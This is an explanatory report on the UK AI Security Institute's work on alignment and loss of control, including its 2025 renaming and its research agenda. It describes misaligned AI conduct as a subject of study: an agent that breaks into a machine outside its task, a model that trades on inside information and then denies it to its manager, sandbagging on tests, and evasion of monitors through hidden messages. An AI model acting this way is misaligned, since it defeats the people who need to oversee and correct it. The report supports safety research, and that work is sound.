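# Alignment and loss-of-control research at the UK AI Security Institute since its 2025 renaming

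## What is the AI Security Institute, and what is meant by loss of control?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. It tests the most advanced AI models before and after release, and studies how such models could cause harm and what might prevent it. Ministers founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name on 14 February 2025. On its government web page, *AI Security Institute*, AISI states its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

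Some of those risks come from people who might use AI to cause harm, and others from AI systems themselves. The most serious risk from the systems themselves is loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. Experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk, according to the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Parliament's upper chamber. The institute itself has become more concerned. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 about a letter from the institute. The institute's staff believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

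### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary announced what became the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. (A foundation model is a large AI model that can be the base for many applications.) Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to both of them. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and wanted it to carry out safety research and help seize the technology's opportunities.

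By September, the research on risk had become prominent. Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" being the usual word for the most capable current models, and told the UK Parliament that the name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The 2025 renaming was therefore not the first time ministers had used a new name to signal what they wanted the work to be.

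Sunak launched the taskforce as a permanent institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. By AISI's count, 28 countries, including the US, China and the EU, signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration, which agreed that AI "poses significant risks". The institute inherited the taskforce's research team, while responsibility for finding new uses for AI in public services stayed in the department as ordinary policy work.

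The founding remit was very broad. In the words of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the new body would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "humanity losing control of AI completely". Ministers called the second of these the most unlikely but extreme risk. An accompanying policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four priorities for early tests:

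- capabilities that malicious people could exploit, such as help with cyber-attacks or chemical weapons
- effects on society, including biased output and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards that developers build into their systems
- loss of control

Beyond testing, the institute was to carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

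The department stated in the founding paper that the institute would not be a regulator. The institute does not declare any system safe and is not responsible for a developer's decision to release one. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily. A year after the launch, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that its test results were not "government safety certificates". The institute could not publish all of the results because they often contained sensitive material.

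AISI has an unusually large technical staff for a government office. The team had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by that May. AISI later reported having over 100 technical staff, on a budget of £66 million a year.

For most of its life, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham dissolved when he took office in the summer of 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other government departments, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026.

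### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to test a computer system for weaknesses. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that can plan and carry out many steps with little human input. The job requires the same skills as breaking into the system, and it can go wrong in two different ways.

In the first case, the operator wants to steal from the computer system, which belongs to somebody else, and the agent follows its instructions exactly. This is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm.

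In the second case, the operator is honest and has named one machine to test. The agent gets stuck, finds that a neighbouring machine holds a password that would help, and breaks into that machine too. The break-in is an unsanctioned action, meaning one outside the scope of the task. It is also a sign of misalignment, in which a system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Alignment is the degree to which a system reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits people have set for it. Misalignment in this sense does not require malice or an inner life, since the agent may simply pursue the goal of the test harder than anyone wanted.

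Overstepping a task falls short of loss of control. If the operator sees the break-in in the logs and shuts the agent down, people have kept control. They would have lost it if the agent had hidden its traces, or had copied itself onto machines the operator could not reach, so that nobody could stop it. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the danger similarly, as the possibility that human overseers could no longer effectively constrain a system's behaviour. It highlighted the abilities to deceive operators, to adapt to human attempts to intervene, and to replicate autonomously, which means that a system makes and runs copies of itself without human help. It also wanted to track the use of AI systems to create more powerful ones, since that could bring rapid advances.

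AI control refers to measures that keep a system safe even if it is misaligned. For the testing agent, these might be a network that blocks every connection to other machines, or a second AI model that reads each command before it runs. Alignment researchers try to produce an agent that would leave the neighbouring machine alone, while AI control researchers assume that it might not and design safeguards for that case.

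A security body will recognise the dishonest operator at once, because here is an attacker with a victim and an intention to do harm, and police forces and intelligence agencies exist to deal with such people. The overstepping agent is harder to place: its operator is honest, the fault may lie in how the developer trained it, and the whole affair looks more like a defective product than a hostile act. The department's definitions of 2023 already reflected the difference, since "AI safety" covered harm both deliberate and accidental, whereas "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attacks by malicious actors. (Read literally, that definition of security leaves out much misuse as well, because the thief attacks with an AI system and not against one.)

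The two cases also call for different tests. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers could build copies of both machines on a closed network, order the agent to break into the neighbouring one, and record whether it succeeds. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice. The testers would give the agent only its legitimate task, leave the neighbouring machine open to attack, and count the runs in which the agent breaks in unasked.

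An agent that fails the capability test cannot break into the neighbouring machine, so it is no danger to that machine whatever its inclinations, provided the testers got the best out of it. The department was already worried in 2023 about evaluators who underestimate a system. A success doesn't show whether the agent would ever break in without an order. It also doesn't separate the two dangers, because the same skill is useful to a thief and to an overstepping agent. A security body can therefore run many tests of hacking ability that are relevant to loss of control without taking any position on misalignment. To learn about the agent's own tendencies, testers have to withhold the order and watch what it does.

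### Work on loss of control before the renaming

The institute's public work before its February 2025 renaming began at Bletchley, where the taskforce and outside partners gave demonstrations to the delegates. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes three of these in some detail, and they happen to match the distinctions above fairly well.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, contributed a capability test. Its researchers told an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target, and gave it no further input. The agent made a plan. In one instance it researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. AISI concluded that agents of the time could act on a plan without human intervention, but regularly got stuck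 and did not perform well enough to fool people.

The second demonstration was about propensity. Apollo Research, a partner of the taskforce, put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. The model had been told that insider trading was illegal. An employee then warned it that the firm might go bankrupt, and a colleague passed on a tip about a coming merger. Nobody told the model to use the tip, but it bought the shares 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had inside information, the model often denied it.

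Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on AI control, had a strong model write code with deliberate security holes and a weaker model look for them. The weaker model missed the holes about half the time. The experiment was a simplified version of a real problem, which is how people can supervise a system that is better than they are at a task, and whether they can use weaker AI systems to check its work.

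The purpose of this work was to show policymakers the state of the field. None of it was strong evidence about real deployments, and AISI did not present it as such. AISI wrote that the trading experiment was a single example and supported no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was in practice.

The institute's regular testing stayed closer to METR's question than to Apollo's. Its February 2024 plan included "autonomous systems" as a separate field, with tests of whether models could copy themselves online, deceive people, or create AI models more capable than themselves. AISI's *Our fourth progress report* lists autonomous systems among the fields covered in an April 2024 exercise on publicly available models, along with cyber, chemistry and biology, and safeguards. The testers recorded whether a model complied with a harmful request, whether its answer was correct, and whether it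 completed a task (AISI, 2024). These are sensible measures of misuse and ability, but they are not designed to detect a model doing something that nobody requested.

By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models and still listed agent capabilities among the areas it evaluated. It openly acknowledged the limits of this approach. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives the aim as measuring the capabilities of systems that may pose risks. In 2023 the department had written of both "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control, but in 2024 the institute described its evaluations mostly in terms of abilities.

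In *Safety cases at AISI*, a post published on 23 August 2024, the institute reasoned that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for irreversible loss of human control, so capability evaluations were enough to show that this particular risk was absent. That argument will no longer hold once models are much more capable, and a developer who wants to claim that a system is safe will then need other grounds.

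The post proposed using safety cases, as engineers in other industries already do. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. AISI has since broken it down into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links them. For the testing agent, the claim might be that it cannot reach any machine beyond the one it is testing. The evidence might be that a red team, people whose job is to defeat the safeguards, tried to get out of the network and failed. The argument then has to show why the failure supports the claim, for instance because the team was skilled and had good reason to try hard.

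AISI conceded that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than those of 2024. It planned to write incomplete safety cases, called sketches, to show where evidence was missing. It would concentrate on loss of control and autonomy. It had started work with two leading AI developers. It had also started work with Apollo Research on tests that look at a model's internal workings, with Redwood Research on AI control, and with the Centre for the Governance of AI on what kinds of evidence should count.

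The post also acknowledges that researchers disagreed on whether sufficiently capable models would try to subvert the measures meant to contain them, and on whether people could supervise systems stronger than themselves even with AI assistance. Some thought progress might level off before any severe risk arose, which would make the work premature. AISI argued that with so much uncertainty it made sense to prepare for both possibilities. That seems right, at least for a body founded to "minimise surprise".

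At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that advanced models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations. According to Ilott and Leung, the agreed text specifically mentioned models' potential ability to evade human oversight.

The safety-case work produced its first results that winter. In November 2024 the institute released a template for what it called an "inability" argument, which suits models too weak to be dangerous, with cyber-attacks as the worked example. According to AISI's *Safety Cases* listing, a sketch for the harder situation, in which a developer relies on AI control, followed on 28 January 2025, seventeen days before the institute changed its name.

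## What did the 2025 renaming drop, add and keep?

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the renaming at the Munich Security Conference. Earlier that week, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration.

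Over the next ten days, the government explained the renaming in a press release, Kyle's Munich speech, a letter and a written statement to Parliament. In all four, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but the four texts differ on loss of control.

### The announcement texts

The UK government said in its 14 February press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious AI risks "with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a human culprit. The release does not mention loss of control or AI systems that act against their instructions.

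The press release's wording left room for work on loss of control to continue, although a reader with no other source could easily conclude that ministers had ended it. The four examples follow the words "such as", and officials also promised research on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", which is broad enough to include almost anything. They explicitly ruled out a focus on bias but did not mention loss of control.

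Kyle did mention loss of control on the same day, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but went on to name three subjects that the institute's scientists were studying: how AI could help with chemical and biological weapons, how it could help with cyber-attacks, and how it "could undermine human control". He then cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the warning that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious people. He said losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", particularly if it were artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

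On 24 February Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. In it, Kyle (2025) repeated the press release's four examples and kept Bengio's warning that risks could come "from the models themselves". He left out the sentence about catastrophe and did not mention human control. On the same day, ministers made a written statement about AISI in both Houses of Parliament. It closely resembles the letter, but after the passage on risks from models, ministers added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Though mild, the phrase puts on the parliamentary record that the problem of dangerous models is part of the institute's job.

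| Text | Risks from people | Risks from AI systems themselves | Bias | Change or continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government press release, 14 February | Weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Not mentioned | Outside the focus | A "reset", though the work "won't change" |
| Kyle in Munich, 14 February | The same, plus help with planning violent acts | Loss of control "would be catastrophic" | Not for the institute's scientists to decide | In line with what most people would expect |
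| Kyle to Onwurah, 24 February | Same four as the press release | Risks "from the models themselves" | Other programmes deal with it | In line with public expectations |
| Written statement on AISI, 24 February | Same four as the press release | The same warning, with the institute "critical" | Other programmes deal with it | Priorities the team "always focussed on" |

The government was also inconsistent about whether it was changing anything. In the press release, officials wrote of a "revitalised" institute and a "reset", but Kyle promised that the work "won't change" and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, ministers said the new name better described what the team had always done.

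### What ministers dropped and added

The renaming clearly dropped bias, which the founding remit had named alongside misinformation. Meyer pointed out that the institute had studied how AI might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services, and had invited grant applications on such subjects. This is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's account that the institute was devoted to security from the beginning.

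It is less clear how much research the decision ended. The renaming may have removed a commitment to study bias more than it stopped a large body of work, since AISI's *Blog*, a dated list of its posts, has no title about bias between the launch and the renaming. But titles are a rough guide, and the institute could have studied bias without writing a post about it.

Excluding freedom of speech is stranger, because it wasn't one of the institute's founding priorities. Ministers may have been thinking of research on misinformation, which opponents often regard as a step towards censorship. They may also have had the US government in mind. Meyer read the renaming as part of a British strategy of falling in line with President Trump, who had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI a few weeks earlier. The timing fits, and Kyle did praise US companies for taking security risks seriously,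 but none of the four texts gives relations with the United States as a reason.

The additions were more concrete. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It would also assess the scientific abilities of AI models with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". (Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers.) He told his Munich audience that the government couldn't discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. The institute did publish some results in July 2026, in a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which it had carried out with its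 US counterpart.

The criminal misuse team's early method tested for misuse, not misalignment. The institute worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. It reworded them to make a large collection, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The tests were limited to text and to single requests, and they recorded whether a model complied, not how much its answer would help a criminal.

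Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" has held fairly well for loss of control. AISI described its mission in a job advert circulating in January 2025 as dealing with cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure, chemical and biological threats, large-scale disruption of society, and "potential loss of control over increasingly powerful AI". It gave the same list in an advert from April 2026, but had changed "AI safety" to "AI security" in the sentence before it. Standard recruitment text is weak evidence of how an organisation spends its time, but AISI would have had little reason to keep advertising loss of control to the researchers it wanted to hire if it had abandoned the work.

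### The objections, and the government's reply

Critics in February 2025 had different objections. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies the effects of AI on society, objected mainly to dropping bias from the AI institute's remit. According to Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that national security was an essential duty and that fast action on criminal misuse was laudable. But he feared that the institute would study a far narrower set of risks and neglect the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report had found discrimination by AI systems to be a well-established harm. Kyle took his warning about dangerous models from the same report.

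Birtwistle also made a practical argument in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He cited scandals over biased AI systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against a technology the government wanted people to adopt. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told the newspaper that the move downgraded ethical considerations. He argued that if ministers took no interest in the data companies use to train AI models, they would be leaving decisions about it to the most powerful internet platforms.

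Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the military use of frontier AI (Khlaaf, 2025). She argued that such models have security weaknesses of their own, and that an adversary might extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the prospect of the AI Security Institute investigating these risks, but feared that it would examine the models only superficially "under the banner of security" and so approve them before they were ready. She wanted evaluations independent of the government's partnerships with industry.

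The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, was mainly concerned about loss of control. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns faults in the thing itself, as in aviation, from security, which usually implies an attacker. The group noted that every harm on the government's list had a clear perpetrator. It compared this focus to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe, and pointed out that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. Meyer also concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on "AI running amok", and asked Hogarth why.

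Meyer's article first appeared just after midnight London time on 14 February, before Kyle had spoken in Munich, and the Center for AI Policy based its argument on the list in the press release. Both turned out to be wrong about what the institute would study. The Center's underlying point was sounder, since a body that takes its priorities from lists of attackers could neglect AI agents that overstep their bounds without anyone deciding that it should.

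When Meyer published, the government had not answered his question about who would monitor bias. Kyle addressed it in his letter to Onwurah, writing that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which covers ways to check that an AI product deserves trust. This partly answered Birtwistle, who had asked whether any plan remained. Kyle did not say who would test the most advanced models for bias, a task the founding paper had given the institute.

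### What the institute wrote down for itself

On 11 March 2025, within four weeks of the renaming, the institute published a post titled *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. The post outlined its technical approach to two problems, misuse and loss of control. The institute was hiring for a Safeguards Analysis team to counter misuse, and for Control and Alignment teams to counter loss of control.

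The post gives a reason for having all three. Safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or monitoring what users ask of it, are designed to stop people, not a misaligned model that deliberately tries to get round them. AI control is meant for that case, but the institute did not expect the known methods to keep working beyond a certain level of capability, because people would no longer be able to check what the system was doing. It therefore wanted research into alignment, so that more capable systems would not try to evade their safeguards.

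The institute could have published this argument unchanged under its old name, because it doesn't depend on the word "security". The surrounding wording did change slightly. AISI introduced the subject as a matter of "security risks" and included loss of control among them without arguing that it belonged there.

The fuller statement followed on 6 May. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* divides the institute's research into risks and solutions. It names six risk domains:

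- **Cyber misuse:** AI systems that support or carry out cyber-attacks.
- **Dual-use science:** scientific abilities that have good uses but could also help someone cause harm.
- **Criminal misuse:** AI systems that support other kinds of crime.
- **Autonomous systems:** misuse that escalates out of control, or systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight.
- **Societal resilience:** risks that emerge as people and organisations adopt AI widely.
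- **Human influence:** AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people.

Two further groups worked across all the domains. One tried to make the measurements more reliable, and the other tried to get the best possible performance out of each model so that the institute would not underestimate its abilities. Research on solutions had the same three parts as in March: safeguards, control and alignment.

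The first three domains closely match the press release's examples, the other three go beyond them, and the research on solutions goes further still. Ministers had described a body concerned with weapons, hackers and fraud. Fewer than twelve weeks later, in the alignment entry, the institute set the goal of keeping AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". It also said that no known method could reliably stop sufficiently capable systems from getting round safeguards and causing harm. The control entry focuses on models that AI companies use inside their own systems, where a model may have access to sensitive code.

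AISI was not entirely consistent about how it chose these subjects. In one passage it prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security, but when it introduces the six domains, the "or" becomes "and". The stricter wording would require a security argument for every subject, and it isn't obvious what that argument would be for emotional attachment to chatbots, which the agenda also covers. In practice, AISI seems to have followed the looser wording.

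The institute also left some of its methods and objectives out of the agenda, saying its work was too sensitive to publish them all, and it gave no details on dual-use science. The published pages therefore probably understate the share of weapons research. They show that loss of control was a priority, but not what share of the institute's effort it received.

### The "Autonomous Systems" entry

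The short definition of autonomous systems begins with misuse, but the entry is mostly about misalignment. AISI starts from the premise that models may become able to cause catastrophic harm on their own. The team's job was to find out whether a system's alignment and the controls around it were sufficient for its abilities, so that it either would not attempt a catastrophe or could not cause one.

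To work out what might go wrong, the team borrowed methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts with an accident, such as a model running on machines that its developer cannot reach, and works backwards to find which failures, alone or together, could lead to it. System-theoretic process analysis starts with the controls. The engineer maps who can give the system orders and what information they get back, then asks what would happen if an order were wrong, late or ignored. Both methods suit loss of control well because they can be applied to cases without an attacker.

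The institute used the results to decide which abilities to test. It had recently built a set of 50 tasks on autonomous replication, for example, and it planned several further kinds of test:

- whether a model could plant weaknesses in a developer's code, or break into a developer's systems to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy
- whether monitoring would still work if models reasoned in ways that people cannot read, or passed hidden messages to one another
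- whether a model could interfere with the training meant to align it, or sabotage research into alignment

AISI was particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test or otherwise hides what it would do. The agenda describes three forms. A model might misbehave so rarely that a small number of test runs would miss it. It might wait to misbehave until it had evidence that the date was later than any pre-release test. Or it might recognise the test and underperform on purpose. Any of these could leave a developer unaware that a model needed stronger safeguards.

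Everything under the heading of existing evaluation methods concerns what models can do. Propensity evaluations appear only among the future objectives. The institute expected to study whether models tried to preserve themselves, subvert controls or cause catastrophic harm directly. It also recognised that a dangerous tendency might appear so rarely that testers would need new techniques to observe it. In May 2025 the institute was therefore still mostly testing capabilities, as in 2024, but it had now publicly committed to testing tendencies as well.

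The entry's language often fits the security label. A model that steals its own weights resembles an employee who misuses their access, and the control team planned to study what it could learn from traditional security, which deals with human threats. Alignment fits less naturally because it aims to produce a system that would not try to steal anything.

### What survived of the work on society

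Meyer was only partly right to conclude that the institute would no longer watch for risks to society. It added societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, after ministers had narrowed its remit. It planned to track how businesses and individuals were using AI, through data, interviews and field observation, and to look for large-scale risks. Its examples included excessive reliance on AI, unstable markets in which many agents trade with one another, threats to economic stability from changes in employment, and failures of infrastructure that depends on AI. The agenda therefore covered jobs, one of Birtwistle's concerns, but had no entry for bias or the environment.

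The institute also kept its work on human influence, a subject it had published on before the renaming. The team ran experiments with volunteers to study open persuasion, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence that people do not notice. One study used a game in which a detective questioned another player, who might be honest or deceptive, to work out that player's gender. An AI chatbot could take either role. The institute wanted to measure how well the chatbot read people's intentions and manipulated them, and it described such behaviour as a "critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". The reasoning is that an AI system might talk people out of restraining it.

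The institute also kept studying misinformation. In September 2025 it published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and that December the journal *Science* published the institute's research on how AI models persuade people. Of the two social harms that the government had named in 2023, the institute kept misinformation as a research subject and dropped bias. Security may explain the difference, since a hostile state might use AI to mislead voters, while a biased recruitment tool has no obvious enemy behind it. But some later work would be hard to justify on security grounds, such as a pilot study, published in February 2026, of how much AI models raise productivity in common workplace tasks.

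### The teams in late 2026

By June 2026, AISI's *About* gave seven examples of the institute's research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Alignment, control and autonomy all directly concern loss of control. The examples did not include criminal misuse, the one team that ministers had announced by name, and the institute's job board, *Current openings at AI Security Institute*, did not list it as a department as of October 2026. A list of examples and a page of eight vacancies can't establish that the team has gone. The institute published research on child sexual abuse material in December 2025 and on fraud in 2026, so work on criminal misuse at least continued.

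The biggest change since the agenda is that autonomous systems no longer has its own team. By April 2026 the institute was publishing under the name "Cyber & Autonomous Systems", and the joint Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team was still recruiting in late November. According to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a general invitation to apply, the team evaluates what models can do in cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research and development. It tests models before release and uses cyber ranges, practice networks where a model can attempt a realistic attack.

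Merging the two subjects makes technical sense. A model that escapes from its developer's systems would need many of a human hacker's skills, and the same practice network can test for both. The risk is that a joint team will mostly study hacking, because ministers and intelligence agencies can use the results immediately. The team's advert warns of harm both from models that people misuse and from models that they deploy "without adequate oversight".

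Another group, the Red Team, has largely taken over testing for misalignment. The team appears to have grown out of Safeguards Analysis. AISI now files early 2025 posts about safeguards under the Red Team's name, and the web address of the team's page still contains the word "safeguards".

The Red Team has three sub-teams, according to a September 2026 advert from the institute. The Misuse sub-team attacks the safeguards meant to stop people from using a model for harm. The Control sub-team works with AI companies to find failures in the measures that restrain their models. The Alignment sub-team looks for misalignment, and its work "centres on loss of control risks", including models sabotaging research or trying to copy themselves out of a developer's systems.

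Visitors tend to see the work on misuse. When a New York Times reporter visited the institute in the spring of 2026, members of the Red Team were getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The Indian Express republished the reporter's article as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

The May 2025 plan grouped capability and propensity evaluations of autonomous systems. By late 2026, the joint cyber team was mainly responsible for evaluating what models can do, and the Red Team's Alignment sub-team for evaluating what they tend to do. The division isn't strict, since the cyber team also investigates models that cheat in its tests.

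The Alignment sub-team is separate from the Alignment team, which looks for ways to make systems trustworthy and appears under solutions on the job board. It is less clear whether the separate Control team of 2025 still exists. The institute still named control as a research area in June 2026, but its posts about it that year came from the Red Team.

AISI's Model Transparency team has no counterpart in the 2025 agenda. According to *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an AISI advert from mid-2026, the team is led by Joseph Bloom and studies whether people can still trust their tests and monitoring as models become harder to understand. Its subjects include evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, and written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. The team has also worked on detecting sandbagging, which the agenda had placed under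 autonomous systems. Dual-use science seems to have become the Chem Bio team, which, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, evaluates chemical and biological risks and develops safeguards against them.

The institute's leadership changed more than its list of subjects. During 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the appointment as cementing the focus on national security. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the letter to Burnham about loss of control. Jade Leung, previously chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

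Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, left in 2026 but stayed on as an adviser. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recommended the institute to senior researchers as a place to study "catastrophic risks or large-scale societal impacts" and see the results turn into policy. His description is much closer to the research agenda than to the February 2025 press release, though he was helping the institute recruit and so had reason to praise it.

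## How does the institute's alignment team try to show that an AI system is safe?

UK AISI's alignment team published its plan, *Alignment Team: Research Agenda*, on 7 May 2025, the day after the institute-wide agenda. The team described the danger as AI systems that are outside human control and autonomously pursue actions that "could lead to egregious harm". It repeated the institute's warning that no known technical mitigation was reliable "past AGI". It set out to establish what a convincing argument for safety would need, and then to get other people to supply the missing parts.

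The institute's alignment team was new. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute began with a single safety-case team and later split it into several, because more speculative risks call for different work. Where companies agree on a threat and have built defences, as with jailbreaks, the institute can try to break them. When it began researching AI control, no developer had control defences for it to attack, and Irving considered alignment subtler still.

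### From a safety case to a research problem

The team starts with a promising proposal for aligning AI systems and writes it out as a safety-case sketch, breaking the main claim into smaller ones until each either has evidence behind it or clearly lacks it. It then restates each unsupported claim as a problem that specialists in an established field would recognise. For example, it turns the problem of how to cope with human judges who are consistently wrong about certain subjects into a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. Finally, the team looks for researchers with the right expertise who have never worked on alignment, and the Alignment Project pays them. The team thought that the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists.

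The method is meant to coordinate research. The team argued that without a map of how the problems fit together, researchers tend to work on those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect the rest.

The team chose to work on honesty first. Many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could use an honest system to check whether a proposed action was dangerous. Honesty is also easier to define than good values.

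The team wanted its arguments to include what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system that meets a given specification, provided the process gets enough good human data, training time and network capacity. The team saw this as a compromise between experiments on current models, which may reveal too little about future ones, and a full mathematical proof of how a neural network behaves, which is probably out of reach. Even a successful guarantee would allow a small rate of failure. Learning theory usually treats such failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where to fail.

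### The debate game

For its first sketch the team used debate, which Irving had proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Debate is a training method for work that people cannot check directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large change to a computer program:

1. One AI system writes the new code.
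2. A second system looks for a flaw, and claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The first system defends its code by tracing what the function does with that input, step by step.
4. The second system disputes a single step, where the code calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company is running a different version.
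5. A human judge checks the version and decides who is right. The winner gets the reward, and training strengthens whatever led to the win.

The judge never has to read the whole program. If the critic is good enough, it can steer the debate towards any false claim in the answer, so the best strategy for both systems should be to tell the truth.

### What the safety case claims

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an imaginary AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy advises the developers but cannot run code. A second copy, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that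 the agent sabotages the research by faking data or slipping false claims into its paper.

The argument that the agent is safe rests on four claims.

| Claim | Support in May 2025 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The system has learned to play the debate game well | Signs that training has levelled off, and weak theoretical evidence that it can find the best strategies | Mostly conjecture |
| A system that plays well gives correct answers | Theory, a proof still to come, and mixed results from small experiments | Part theory, part conjecture |
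| It stays correct during deployment | Training continues while the system is in use | Fairly strong, if the company sets up the training properly |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Analysis of how sabotage could happen, and a calculation | Plausible, but only for this kind of setting |

The first claim has the largest gap. Developers can see that a system has stopped improving, but it may have stopped short of the best strategy. The team thought the most likely reason would be that the model was holding back, but it called this "mostly a hunch" and left the space for evidence blank.

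To support the second claim, the team imagined an exhaustive debate that followed every possible argument and counterargument and had a judge rule on each. Such a debate would be impossible to run in practice, but its conclusions would probably be true. A real debate follows only one path, but it can still be informative, just as a single game of Go gives some evidence of which player is stronger without covering every possible move. The team then needed a proof that the short debate gives nearly the same answers as the exhaustive one, and grounds for thinking that small differences between them don't matter. It did not supply those grounds, which left another gap in its argument. Earlier experiments had found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a text the judge had not read, but not when the debaters and the judge had much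 the same information.

For the third claim, the company would put the agent's actions to debate for as long as it is in use and retrain it regularly, so that a model that had only pretended to be honest in training would face the same pressure to be honest afterwards.

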